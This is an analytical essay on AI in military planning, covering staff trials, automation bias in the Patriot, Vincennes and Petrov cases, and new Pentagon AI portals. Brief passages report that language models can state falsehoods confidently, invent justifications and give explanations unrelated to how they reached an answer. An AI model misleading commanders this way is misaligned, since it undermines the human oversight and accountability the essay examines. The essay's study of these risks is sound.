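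The staff produced three complete orders in the rotation, each in about 23 hours. The captains say this kept to the one-third rule, so the brigade must have had nearly three days for each operation. They call this pace much faster than most brigades' in such exercises, but they give no figures for other brigades. If the cycle with the twenty-minute talk was typical, the staff still needed about ten hours to turn the draft into the finished order.

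On the 24-hour mission described at the start, the staff had an hour and a half to write the order. The talk and the draft would take 50 minutes. If officers could check the draft in 20 minutes, they would have 20 minutes left to extend the war game from two hours to two hours and twenty minutes. The extra time would help, but it is less than half of what another game would take. The larger gains probably came from other uses. The staff had AI extract tasks and deadlines from the division's order, so that the first warning order went out within an hour. They also had it redraft timelines and matrices after each change to the plan.

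In most of this work, officers could compare the output with something they already knew, which helps a team do well. The plans officer, for instance, had just said what the order was supposed to contain. The captains list errors that the section chiefs caught, including wrong unit names, phase lines in the wrong order, invented control measures, and travel times off by thirty to sixty minutes. They credit training and discipline. The list leaves out any errors that everybody missed, and the captains give no count of either kind, so the brigade's w remains unknown.

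The staff did not ask AI for courses of action. The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer built them by hand at the map, and the captains regard keeping AI out of this step as the right boundary and their most important finding. They did not try the alternative, so this is a judgement about how command should work. The rotation therefore supports the claim that AI can do staff work faster, but it offers little evidence on the larger claim that AI gives commanders more options.

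One use came closer to the larger claim. The executive officer had an AI tool write pointed questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery support if the main attack broke through half an hour early, and took them to a staff meeting. Unlike a bad course of action, which can lose a battle, a bad question wastes only a minute, so the officers had little to lose by considering all of them.

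### Five enemy plans at Fort Leavenworth

*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026), published in the Army's Field Artillery bulletin, describes the third trial. A group of students at the Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, which had no intelligence officer, had to decide which of five enemy COAs was under way in a fictional campaign. They gave Claude the scenario documents and templates for staff products, and told it to cite its sources and ask for clarification when reports were missing or contradictory.

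The instructors then issued 40 pieces of news. Claude updated its assessment after each one, and about every ten it made a table for the students to debate. At the end it put the probability of an envelopment on one axis at 60 to 65 percent, an attack on another at 30 to 35 percent, and anything else at no more than a few percent. The students gave more weight than Claude did to the heavy bridging equipment on the second axis, though Claude's report did note it as a sign of more than a diversion. The students let Claude's assessment continue as a contrary view.

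The task requires abductive reasoning, which Johnson and others thought machine learning could not do. The output looks like competent intelligence work. But Noll and McConnell do not report which course of action the scenario's enemy actually followed, how other groups did without AI, or what the students would have concluded on their own. Even knowing the enemy's choice would reveal little about the quality of the forecast, because a forecast of 60 to 65 percent should be wrong more than a third of the time. Judging whether the odds were well chosen would take dozens of similar exercises.

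They value the trial mainly for its effect on the students, who learned by having to prove the model wrong or by seeing connections they had missed. That may be true, and it matches what Barry and Wilcox observed in a War College seminar. But the task was demanding, because the students had to judge when an intelligence assessment was wrong and none of them was an intelligence specialist.

### Centaurs

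Noll and McConnell open with a remark by Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, that a weak player with a machine and a better process beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. He based it on a 2005 online tournament that let people play with computers. Two amateurs using three ordinary computers won. Chess players call such a team a centaur, after the half-human, half-horse creature. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied the term to warfare, arguing that the best systems would combine human and machine intelligence.

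Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox, all of the Army War College, extend the idea to the highest level of command in another article for the Modern War Institute. Their "strategic centaur" is a senior leader who uses AI to see further and faster but keeps control of the decision. They contrast it with the minotaur, a human body with a bull's head, which stands for people carrying out a machine's instructions. They expect tactical units to drift towards the minotaur because it is faster, and think this may be appropriate at that level, but they want strategic leaders to resist it.

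They say their case rests on observed performance, experience of war and planning, and more than a decade of research, but the article reports no test of a strategic centaur. Its main evidence comes from chess, and they admit some of its limits. They note that the human adds nothing when a player has only thirty to sixty seconds for a move. Computers have also become far stronger since 2005, and the formula suggests that once the machine is nearly always right, a person who occasionally overrules it will usually make things worse, however good the process.

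Their example of a minotaur is Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, whose reviews reportedly took twenty seconds. Kahn and colleagues think such early reports were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders chose to accept. If so, the case illustrates the rules commanders set for machines more than it illustrates machines taking control, and a centaur could set the same rules.

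Still, Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox are probably right to place centaur teams in strategy. Such teams have tended to outperform both the person and the machine working alone when the person was the stronger of the two. People are more likely to be the stronger partner in strategy, where data are sparse and aims conflict, than in routing aircraft. Strategic decisions also usually allow more than sixty seconds. But they seldom meet Kahneman's conditions, so a general may never learn which of the machine's recommendations should have been rejected.

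## Automation bias in planning

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants, even when other available evidence contradicts it. The psychologists Mosier and Skitka, whom Kahn and colleagues quote in their study of West Point cadets, called it a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people use the machine as a shortcut instead of looking for and weighing the evidence themselves. A staff officer who accepts wrong advice from a machine has not necessarily shown this bias or reasoned badly, because the advice may have been the best evidence available.

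Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which people act on wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) illustrates omission with the first fatal U.S. crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. A white trailer was in plain view through the windscreen, but the system failed to distinguish it from the bright sky, and the driver was watching a film.

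The same brief describes a case of automation bias that did not involve AI. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, because faulty accounting software showed money missing. Officials had substantial evidence that the software was unreliable, yet they preferred the unlikely explanation that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves. This case resembles staff work more than the military cases do, because the officials had years to think and faced no emergency.

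### Relatives of automation bias

Several other habits can look the same from outside. The examples below are invented.

| Behaviour | What happens | At a river crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Commission error | People act on wrong output despite contrary evidence | The software marks a bridge as intact, a scout has reported it down, and the staff sends tanks to it |
| Omission error | People do nothing because the machine flagged nothing | The software lists no threat to the bridge, so the staff ignores a report of enemy engineers nearby |
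| Complacency | People stop checking, whether or not the machine is wrong | Nobody reads the scouts' reports any more, though today the software is right |
| Anchoring | People stay too close to a first figure or draft, whoever supplied it | A captain guesses 40 casualties, and every later estimate stays near 40 |
| Algorithm aversion | People reject output that is more reliable than their own judgement | The staff ignores an accurate travel time because a computer produced it |
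| Reasonable reliance | People follow a tool that is usually right and have no good evidence against it | The staff uses the software's map, which happens to contain an error |

Complacency is a state of attention that can last for months without harm, until the machine makes a mistake that somebody should have caught. Anchoring on a draft can happen whether a person or a machine wrote it. To separate anchoring from automation bias, a researcher could give two staffs the same draft, labeled as a computer's work for one and a captain's for the other. If both stay equally close to the draft, the computer label is not the reason.

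Reasonable reliance is the hardest to separate, and a little arithmetic helps. Suppose that software judges whether a bridge is intact and is right 90 percent of the time. An officer studying a blurred photograph is right 70 percent of the time. Their errors are independent, and beforehand the bridge was as likely to be standing as not. If they disagree, one of two things has happened:

- the software is right and the officer wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27
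- the officer is right and the software wrong: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07

If planning software is right 90 percent of the time about whether a bridge is standing, a photograph is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the software is right in 79 percent of the cases where they disagree (0.27 / 0.34). An officer should then follow the software, and will be wrong in about one disagreement in five without any bias. If the officer instead has a report from a scout at the bridge who is right 99 percent of the time, the software is right in only 8 percent of disagreements (0.009 / 0.108), and an officer who still follows it is showing automation bias. Both officers may send tanks to a ruined bridge. To tell them apart, an investigator has to know what other evidence each had and how good it was.

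### Patriot, Vincennes and Petrov

Writers on automation bias return to a few military accidents, which fit the definition less neatly than their reputation suggests.

Patriot is the U.S. Army's air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a history of the system by an Army psychologist who first worked on it in the late 1970s. Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and targets are harder to identify, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot fired at Iraqi Scud missiles in engagements too fast for manual control, and the Army came away with great confidence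 in the system. Hawley warned against this confidence in a 1992 paper, but the Army went on to reduce its crews' experience and training.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. This looks like a commission error. Hawley and the 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues both describe a force that had learned to trust the system without question. They show less clearly that the crew had evidence contradicting the system, which the strict definition of a commission error requires.

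The F-18 shootdown is harder to classify. After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the system fired as soon as a launcher was available. The missile searched for the nonexistent target and found the F-18. The officer did not know, or did not remember, what the system would do next, but he had not accepted a bad recommendation. An Army board concluded that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight. The failure to abort may have been automation bias if the board was right,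 but Hawley's view implies that the cause was confusion about the system's settings.

Blame may also lie beyond the operators. Lauren Kahn's chapter in *Human, Machine, War* (Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, 2025) traces automation bias to the individual, the design of the system and the organisation, and notes that established practice in Patriot units compounded the machine's error. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) looks at how armed forces buy software. Contractors often write it with little input from its users, and operators see it only in final testing, when it is too late to change the basic design. Ding argues that such choices set the operators up to fail in both the Patriot and Vincennes cases. His account does not exclude automation bias, but it suggests that warning crews about it would leave much of the cause in place.

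On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis air defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. The Stanley Center, a policy organisation, presents this as a standard case of over-trust, in which Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter and the crew trusted the system too much to object. But according to a 2024 brief by Kahn and her co-authors, Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, and the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

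The brief treats the incident in more detail than the Stanley Center does and is probably the better guide. If it is right, the Vincennes is not an example of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues' cadet study instead uses the incident to illustrate algorithm aversion, saying that the crew rejected the system's output. That may also go too far, because the 2024 brief says only that the crew did not seem to recognise what the system was showing, and people cannot reject information they have not taken in. A misreading under stress, perhaps made more likely by a confusing display, would explain the facts without automation bias or algorithm aversion.

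In the third case, an officer avoided automation bias. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how, just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The Soviet Union was on alert, having shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard three weeks earlier. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar had confirmed nothing.

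Petrov avoided a commission error by relying on evidence that contradicted the alarm. But his case is a poor argument for trusting people over machines in general, because the crew of the Vincennes also followed their own expectation when the machine indicated something else. They expected an attack and mistook an airliner for an attacking aircraft. Petrov expected a real attack to look different from what his screen showed. His expectation was better than theirs, and he had formed it before the alarm went off.

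### How knowledge of AI changes reliance

Accident records can't be used to measure how common automation bias is, because nobody investigates the days when a crew trusts the machine and it is right. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tried to measure it by testing 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants did the aircraft task that the West Point cadets later took, with five practice rounds that gave feedback and ten real ones. The instructions described the adviser, whether AI or human, as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

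Respondents switched their answer after 23 percent of the recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on the respondent's AI background, an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20 percent for those with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Among respondents grouped by familiarity alone, the rate rose more steeply, from 19 to 29 percent, then fell to 22. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People with no knowledge of AI distrust it, beginners trust it too readily, and experts know when to check it.

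This explanation is plausible, and one detail supports it well. Among respondents who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose with AI background, from about half to nearly 70 percent.

The curve is weaker evidence of bias than its name suggests. Switching counts as reliance whether the advice was good or bad, so a higher rate is not necessarily worse. Respondents also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53 percent, when guessing would give 50 percent. The screen showed the evidence against wrong advice, but most people could hardly interpret it, and someone who cannot do a task has some reason to take advice. The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few people. The index averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so its highest value, 0.86, is more than four standard deviations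 above the mean.

The experiment's nine conditions, including one without any advice, seem to have been equally likely, so about half the recommendations were wrong, an error rate no army would accept in a tool it fielded. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If so, the experiment may understate the bias that a good planning tool would cause.

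Horowitz and Kahn's respondents were members of the public, which limits the study as evidence about officers. They defend the choice by arguing that junior personnel do this kind of identification and that there is no reason to expect them to differ from the public. The later West Point study provides a reason, because cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as comparable civilians. But that difference rests on only 20 errors by cadets, and the study does not explain it. Cadets scored higher on AI background and far higher in practice (77 percent against 52), but the gap remained when the researchers controlled for these and other factors, and neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would make the error. The curve from the first experiment therefore did not reappear in the second, though with so few errors a weak effect would be easy to miss.

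Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They leave sergeants and mid-career and senior officers to later research, so as of May 2026 the evidence covered people who had not yet commanded anyone. The advice participants received was a single word about an aircraft. No comparable experiment seems to have tested serving officers on a language model's plan, where errors are scattered through several pages and some are matters of opinion. The closest evidence is mixed. Doctors made too little use of GPT-4's good diagnoses, while one team at the Army War College defended Donovan's faulty plan after discovering the fault.

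### When no alarm sounds

A Patriot operator has to make a decision about a track on a screen, whereas a planning staff may use a document without anyone ever deciding to trust it. Automation bias could enter planning in several ways.

Automation bias can first enter planning in the statement of the problem. Suppose division orders a brigade only to keep an enemy reserve away from the river, but the brigade's software reads the order and writes that the main task is to seize a crossing by dawn. The staff might spend its 8 hours comparing crossing sites, and compare them well. It would be solving the wrong problem without having accepted a wrong recommendation. The Marine students whom Chapa and Cantu studied used their tool mostly in mission analysis, where this error would occur, so planners are exposed to it. The effect is an inference, though, and it may be ordinary anchoring, which a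 captain's draft would cause just as well.

Lists of options can lead to errors of omission. A ranked list of ten COAs looks complete, so a staff that would have thought of an eleventh may stop looking. Neither aircraft experiment could measure this, because respondents who received no advice had no chance to change their answer, and the researchers could not see whether the lack of advice misled anyone. The War College exercise in which nobody mentioned Taiwan may be an example, but no group worked without the AI for comparison, so it is unclear whether the students would have raised Taiwan unaided. The Air Force's second sprint suggests that a long list can also prevent omissions by reminding a battle manager of a satellite he would have forgotten, and the same list could have both effects.

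Fluent writing can also lead to automation bias. In the sentence "The tanks will reach the bridge by 0400, before the enemy can reinforce it," a route planner can check the arrival time, but the claim about the enemy is a guess stated just as confidently. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that language models can mislead users by presenting false information confidently, inventing justifications, and making people more willing to accept bad recommendations. It does not report an experiment on military staffs. Kahn and colleagues summarise some research showing that both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A planning tool's explanations would therefore help only within a narrow range of complexity.

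Fatigue seems the most obvious way for automation bias to enter planning. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents switched to the advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when they had less time and more of the aircraft was hidden. Some of that increase is sensible, because people with worse evidence of their own should rely more on advice. A seven-second limit also differs from working after twenty hours without sleep. The 101st Airborne's section chiefs caught errors in the AI's drafts, but nobody counted the errors they missed. Researchers have measured the effect of difficulty and, outside the military, of explanations. The effects of problem framing, omitted options and staff exhaustion are still only inferred.

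An organisation can produce the same result even when no individual is biased. If a division told its brigades to start from the software's draft and justify every change in writing, a sensible major with three hours left would change very little. Kahn and colleagues make this point about standing procedures in general, and attribute the fault to the senior officers who wrote the rules. CSET adds that ease of use can itself lead an organisation willing to take high risks into hasty decisions.

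Policymakers have focused less on planning tools than on weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy, 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that gives commanders ranked courses of action. They argue that such software has drawn little scrutiny because people assume a human makes the decision.

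### Remedies and what they cost

Putting a person in charge of the machine does little to remedy automation bias. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that it gives false security and makes the results of some tasks worse. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can. Commanders also increased human control over Patriot in 2003 by adding a second look, and this preceded the loss of the F-18.

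A better-supported remedy is for people to form their own estimate before they see the machine's. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as finding that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. In both aircraft experiments, every respondent answered before receiving advice, so the error rates may be lower than those of a staff that opens the software's draft first. Neither experiment included such a group for comparison. In the brigade, the executive officer and the intelligence and operations officers could each spend 20 minutes writing down where they think the enemy reserve is and what would make the mission fail. If they worked in parallel, this would take about 4 percent of the staff's 8 hours. The commander's own mission analysis, which the MDMP already requires, serves the same purpose if the commander finishes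 it before reading the draft.

Asking for rival drafts is a popular idea, but it has less evidence behind it. If three plans disagree about the enemy's reserve, the staff can see that at least one of them rests on an assumption. But three drafts from one model may all make the same assumption. Byun and Wilder found that telling a model to look for what others had missed reduced shared errors but did not reliably remove them. Gallitelli lists predictable results, along with overreliance, among the unsolved problems of bringing AI into military planning. A staff would probably learn more from one draft and a second that has to argue against it. At two minutes a page, one officer would need an hour to read three ten-page drafts. Three officers could read one each in 20 minutes and compare them in another ten, finishing in half an hour.

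Stating uncertainty is the one remedy that both experiments partly tested, by labelling the advice as either well tested or still in testing. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source was labelled well tested. Civilians responded more weakly, and those with below-average trust in AI largely ignored the label. This shows that people can act on a statement about reliability, but not that doing so improves decisions, because the researchers made the well-tested advice wrong as often as the other kind. A stated probability is useful to planners only if somebody has compared earlier ones with what happened. In the Fort Leavenworth trial, Claude gave a 60 to 65 percent probability of an enemy envelopment, with no such record to support it. CSET also stresses that some uncertainty, such as what the enemy will do, will remain however good the software is.

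Almost everyone recommends training as the remedy. The cadets' low error rate is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues did not assign training at random, and West Point differs from civilian universities in many other ways. After 2003 the Army changed its Patriot courses to include incidents like the ones in Iraq and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks that admitting the system can be wrong was perhaps the most important change. But the courses did not become much longer, and he doubts whether any training can make people good at watching a nearly autonomous system for hours. If the curve is real, a little training makes a complete beginner more reliant on the system, so an hour's introduction to a planning tool could be worse than none. This is only a possibility, because the experiment compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

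Less automation bias does not necessarily mean better use of AI. On the West Point study's rough measure, the cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the civilians did, and a course that taught only distrust of the software might make this worse. In the bridge example, an officer who always trusted a blurred photograph over the software would be wrong in 79 percent of the cases where the two disagreed. Training therefore needs to include both planted errors and cases in which the software is right and the officer's first impression is wrong, so that an officer cannot pass by always agreeing or always objecting. CSET recommends examinations for operators, regular certification of units and a record of every incident. Such a record would also supply the counts of missed errors that the military trials lack. CSET bases these recommendations on analysis and has not tested them.

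Improving the software would spare the staff some of this work. In Ding's one favourable case, the 2021 airlift from Kabul, the U.S. Air Force used software that its developers revised repeatedly with its users. By contrast, the Army War College programme that paid for Donovan could not pay to correct the faults that players found. Repeated revision takes money and programmers' time outside the 8 hours.

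The time AI saves may not cover the checks needed to guard against automation bias. If AI cut the drafting of courses of action from 90 minutes to one, as a generous reading of the Air Force's results might suggest, the staff would gain 89 minutes. As an illustration, 20 minutes of independent estimates, 30 for rival drafts and 30 for checking the assumptions in the chosen plan would use 80 of them. If AI saved only about 20 minutes, as with the 101st's dictated order, the same checks would leave the staff an hour worse off than before. The staff could shorten the checks by testing only the assumptions that would change the commander's choice, such as how soon the enemy reserve can reach the river, and accepting the rest of the draft as it stands.

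## What changes in the commander's own decision

To test only the assumptions that would change the commander's choice, a staff has to know what the choice is about. In the MDMP, the commander and staff work this out together. The commander hears the staff's mission analysis, gives guidance, and later argues over the first sketches of each COA. By the time the staff recommends a COA, the commander has helped decide what the COAs should achieve.

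Options that arrive in seconds may cut short the commander's own thinking about the problem. In *Coup d'oeil or coup d'AI?*, a 2024 collection from CHACR, a British research centre at Camberley, Lieutenant General Jonathon Riley recalls General Rupert Smith's account of what a general does. A general recognises a problem in its entirety, defines what is likely to be decisive, and changes the situation to advantage. A commander who receives a finished list of options has only the last part left to do, because whoever made the list has already decided what the problem is. For example, a brigade's software might rank six crossing sites by time and expected losses. The commander could compare them carefully and pick the best, but all six would mean crossing tonight. The list would not include waiting a day for more artillery, or asking division whether it still needs the crossing.

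Speed may also worsen a commander's faults. The collection's introduction argues that rash commanders seize on the first sign that supports what they already wanted to do, and that hesitant ones put off deciding if better information may arrive soon. Software that can always produce ten more options gives a hesitant commander a reason to keep waiting.

The three captains from the 101st Airborne reported a more encouraging result. They say in their Modern War Institute article that the real gain from AI was "cognitive time" for the commander and staff to do the conceptual work. But their officers built the COAs by hand and used software mainly to write up the results. Having AI generate the COAs also saves time, but commanders then miss some of the discussions that help them understand the problem. Nobody seems to have timed how commanders divide their hours with and without AI, so the shift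 from framing problems to choosing among options is still mostly a prediction.

### What U.S. headquarters have been given

The tools that could bring about this shift are recent. On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a portal with a version of Google's Gemini. According to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the portal's tools are allowed to handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, reported that the portal runs only on the department's nonclassified network and reminds users to double-check its output. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all personnel that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". A battle rhythm is a headquarters' daily cycle of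 meetings and reports.

Use of GenAI.mil spread fast. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* claimed more than a million users after two months, and Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) reported almost 1.7 million in July. These figures count everyone who has used the portal for any purpose, so they don't show how many people plan operations with it. The Navy ordered its commands to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April 2026, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), and bars them from entering personally identifiable or protected health information.

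The Pentagon announced two more systems on 31 August 2026, Grok for Government and ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's military version of ChatGPT (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Department of War describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work, including planning. OpenAI and Pentagon officials said on background that they do not want the portal's models used for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). OpenAI has said that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power to suit combat.

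Headquarters normally classify the plan for a real operation, so under the secrecy limit a brigade could use GenAI.mil for exercises, doctrine and supply paperwork but not for its actual order. Unclassified inputs can also be risky when combined. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom describes a hypothetical system that reads maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment records, each properly protected. If asked which units will have trouble in the next 60 days, the system could produce an assessment more sensitive than any of its sources.

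Agent Network, which the Pentagon unveiled on 25 June 2026 according to MeriTalk, is closer to command. Its agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners and Palantir and Lumbra as contractors. The department says the system does not select or strike targets on its own and commanders remain in charge of every decision. On a separate page, the department gives the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

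The release promises testing and oversight but gives no figures for the quality of the options. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme calls tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and expects governing them all to be nearly impossible. The article also cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model does a limited amount of computing for each fragment of text and so must fail at tasks that need more. An agent can get round part of this limit by handing calculations to another program, such as a route planner, but it cannot do this for a judgement about what the enemy wants.

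### A tidy draft and a missing choice

U.S. Forces Japan has used such tools on a real campaign plan. Denzel (2026), a Marine planner at the headquarters, reports in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* that the planners worked largely on classified networks with Maven Smart System, which gave them Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. They also tried Ask Sage, a service that offers several companies' models. Denzel's two findings are in tension.

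The first is the danger that a plan will look finished although nobody has decided which objective should suffer when there are not enough resources for all of them. The models readily produced well-organised plans with evenly weighted objectives and balanced lines of effort, which can give this impression. Denzel says he has seen staffs accept coherent AI recommendations in place of a decision. He concedes that staffs made over-balanced plans long before AI, but drafting them took so long that planners had to spend time on the hard parts.

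Denzel's second finding is that comparing several drafts can reveal problems that a single draft would not. U.S. Forces Japan handles military readiness, relations with an ally, policy and diplomacy, under different authorities and with different measures of success. Each time a model organised these duties into a single scheme, it promoted one role at the expense of another, and each scheme failed in a different place. Since a new draft took almost no effort, the planners could compare these failures. They advised the commander to stop looking for one overall purpose and accept three roles, each with its own missions and priorities.

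The planners judged their own work and had no comparison group. A sceptic could also say that they postponed the choice, because if each of the three roles has its own priorities, someone still has to rank the roles when two of them need the same aircraft or the same week of the staff's time. Denzel answers that the headquarters exists to hold these duties together and cannot merge them into one hierarchy. That may be true of a peacetime headquarters in an allied country, but it would be little help to a brigade in combat.

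His method does carry over. Suppose division wants the brigade across the river by dawn and also wants it fit to attack again the next day. A single draft might hide the conflict with a phrase like "cross by dawn while preserving combat power". Of two rival drafts, one might have the brigade across by 0500 with 40 vehicles lost and the other by 1100 with 15 lost. The commander can then ask division whether crossing six hours earlier is worth losing 25 more vehicles. Denzel wants staffs to brief every AI-made framing along with where it fails, so that commanders can see what they are being asked to give up.

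### Grant at Vicksburg

Rival drafts help a commander who can understand them, but Hill and Blair are concerned with plans that no human can follow. They argue that the more original a machine's strategy is, the harder it will be to understand, because the system looks for whatever works and does not have to reason as people do. Asking for an explanation may not help, since a system can produce a plausible account that has little to do with how it reached its answer. They compare this to parents explaining Christmas presents with a story about reindeer. They also do not think that training officers to be more sceptical will solve the problem, because scepticism takes up the time that AI was meant to save.

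Their historical case is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863. Ulysses Grant's attempts to take Vicksburg, a Confederate fortress on the Mississippi, had stalled. He decided to cross the river, leave his supply lines behind, march between two enemy forces and attack the city from the rear. William Sherman, his most capable subordinate, warned him that an enemy "would be glad to manoeuvre a year" to get him into that position. Sherman obeyed anyway. The army crossed on 30 April, and Vicksburg surrendered on 4 July.

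The case fits their problem less well than it seems, because Sherman understood the plan and thought it was wrong. Grant could also give a reason for it. Confederate cavalry had destroyed his depot at Holly Springs the previous December, and his army had then fed itself from the Mississippi countryside. Sherman could have checked that reasoning by counting wagons and days of food. Many good ideas are hard to think of but fairly easy to check once proposed. A commander who cannot follow how the software arrived at a plan may still be able to test the three or four facts the plan depends on.

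Vicksburg is also famous because the plan worked. In November 1864 the Confederate general John Bell Hood marched into Tennessee, hoping to undo Sherman's gains in Georgia by striking far behind him. That plan was bold too, but it wrecked Hood's army at Franklin and Nashville. A commander looking at a baffling plan has to ask how often such plans succeed.

Hill and Blair's remedy is to have several separately built systems check one another. Suppose that of every 100 AI plans that look wrong to a good commander, 10 are brilliant and 90 are bad. Two other systems review each plan, and each approves 80 percent of the brilliant ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, 6.4 brilliant plans and 3.6 bad ones get through (10 × 0.8² and 90 × 0.2²), so nearly two thirds of the approved plans are good. If the reviewers learned from similar data and each approves 60 percent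 of the bad plans, 32.4 bad ones get through, and only about one approved plan in six is good. The remedy therefore depends almost entirely on how different the systems are. In both cases, it also rejects more than a third of the brilliant plans.

The remedy draws on artillery practice, which includes correcting the aim by watching where the first shells land. That practice is a weaker guide for planning, because a campaign may have several good plans or none, while a target has one correct firing solution. A gunner can also measure how far a shell fell from the target, but disagreement between AI systems shows only how much their plans differ, not how far any of them is from a good plan.

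Hill and Blair are more convincing when they argue that trust should come from results. Sherman followed Grant because he knew him. A staff could build similar trust by having a system plan many exercises and recording how its strangest ideas turned out, though this would only show how well the system performs in exercises. Besides AlphaGo's move 37, they cite DeepMind's AlphaStar, whose StarCraft II strategies leading players found extremely unusual. Their view that war will offer the same opportunities for unusual strategies is a prediction.

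### Who answers for the order

If a commander follows such a plan and it fails, Riley holds the commander responsible, because commanders may delegate troops, resources and tasks but not ultimate responsibility. He adds that a general who let AI make moral or legal judgements would still be accountable for the consequences.

Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, is less confident that accountability will last without deliberate effort. Drawing on his experience as a staff officer in the Pentagon, the White House and the intelligence community, he wants agencies to automate much of their routine work. But he warns that too much automation would break the chain of human accountability that good government depends on.

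Both can be right, because answering for an order means both taking the blame for it and being able to explain it. Riley's rule settles who takes the blame, and commanders have always signed orders full of other people's work. Explaining the order is a separate matter. If a crossing fails because the enemy reserve was much closer than the plan assumed, an inquiry can ask the intelligence officer why he put it 40 kilometres away. His reason may be bad, but the army can learn from it and retrain or dismiss him. If software supplied the figure and no officer examined it, the commander still takes the blame, but nobody can say how the mistake happened.

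A staff could close much of this gap by naming an officer for each important assumption who must be able to defend it, whoever or whatever drafted it. Ten assumptions at ten minutes each would take 100 minutes of officers' time, spread over several sections. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose something similar in "narrative audits", which record a commander's reasoning so that others can hold the commander to it. They also want a log of bias in command decisions. Such records remain useful despite Hill and Blair's doubts about machine explanations, because a log can record which reports the software had and what the staff asked it, even if nobody can reconstruct the calculation in between.

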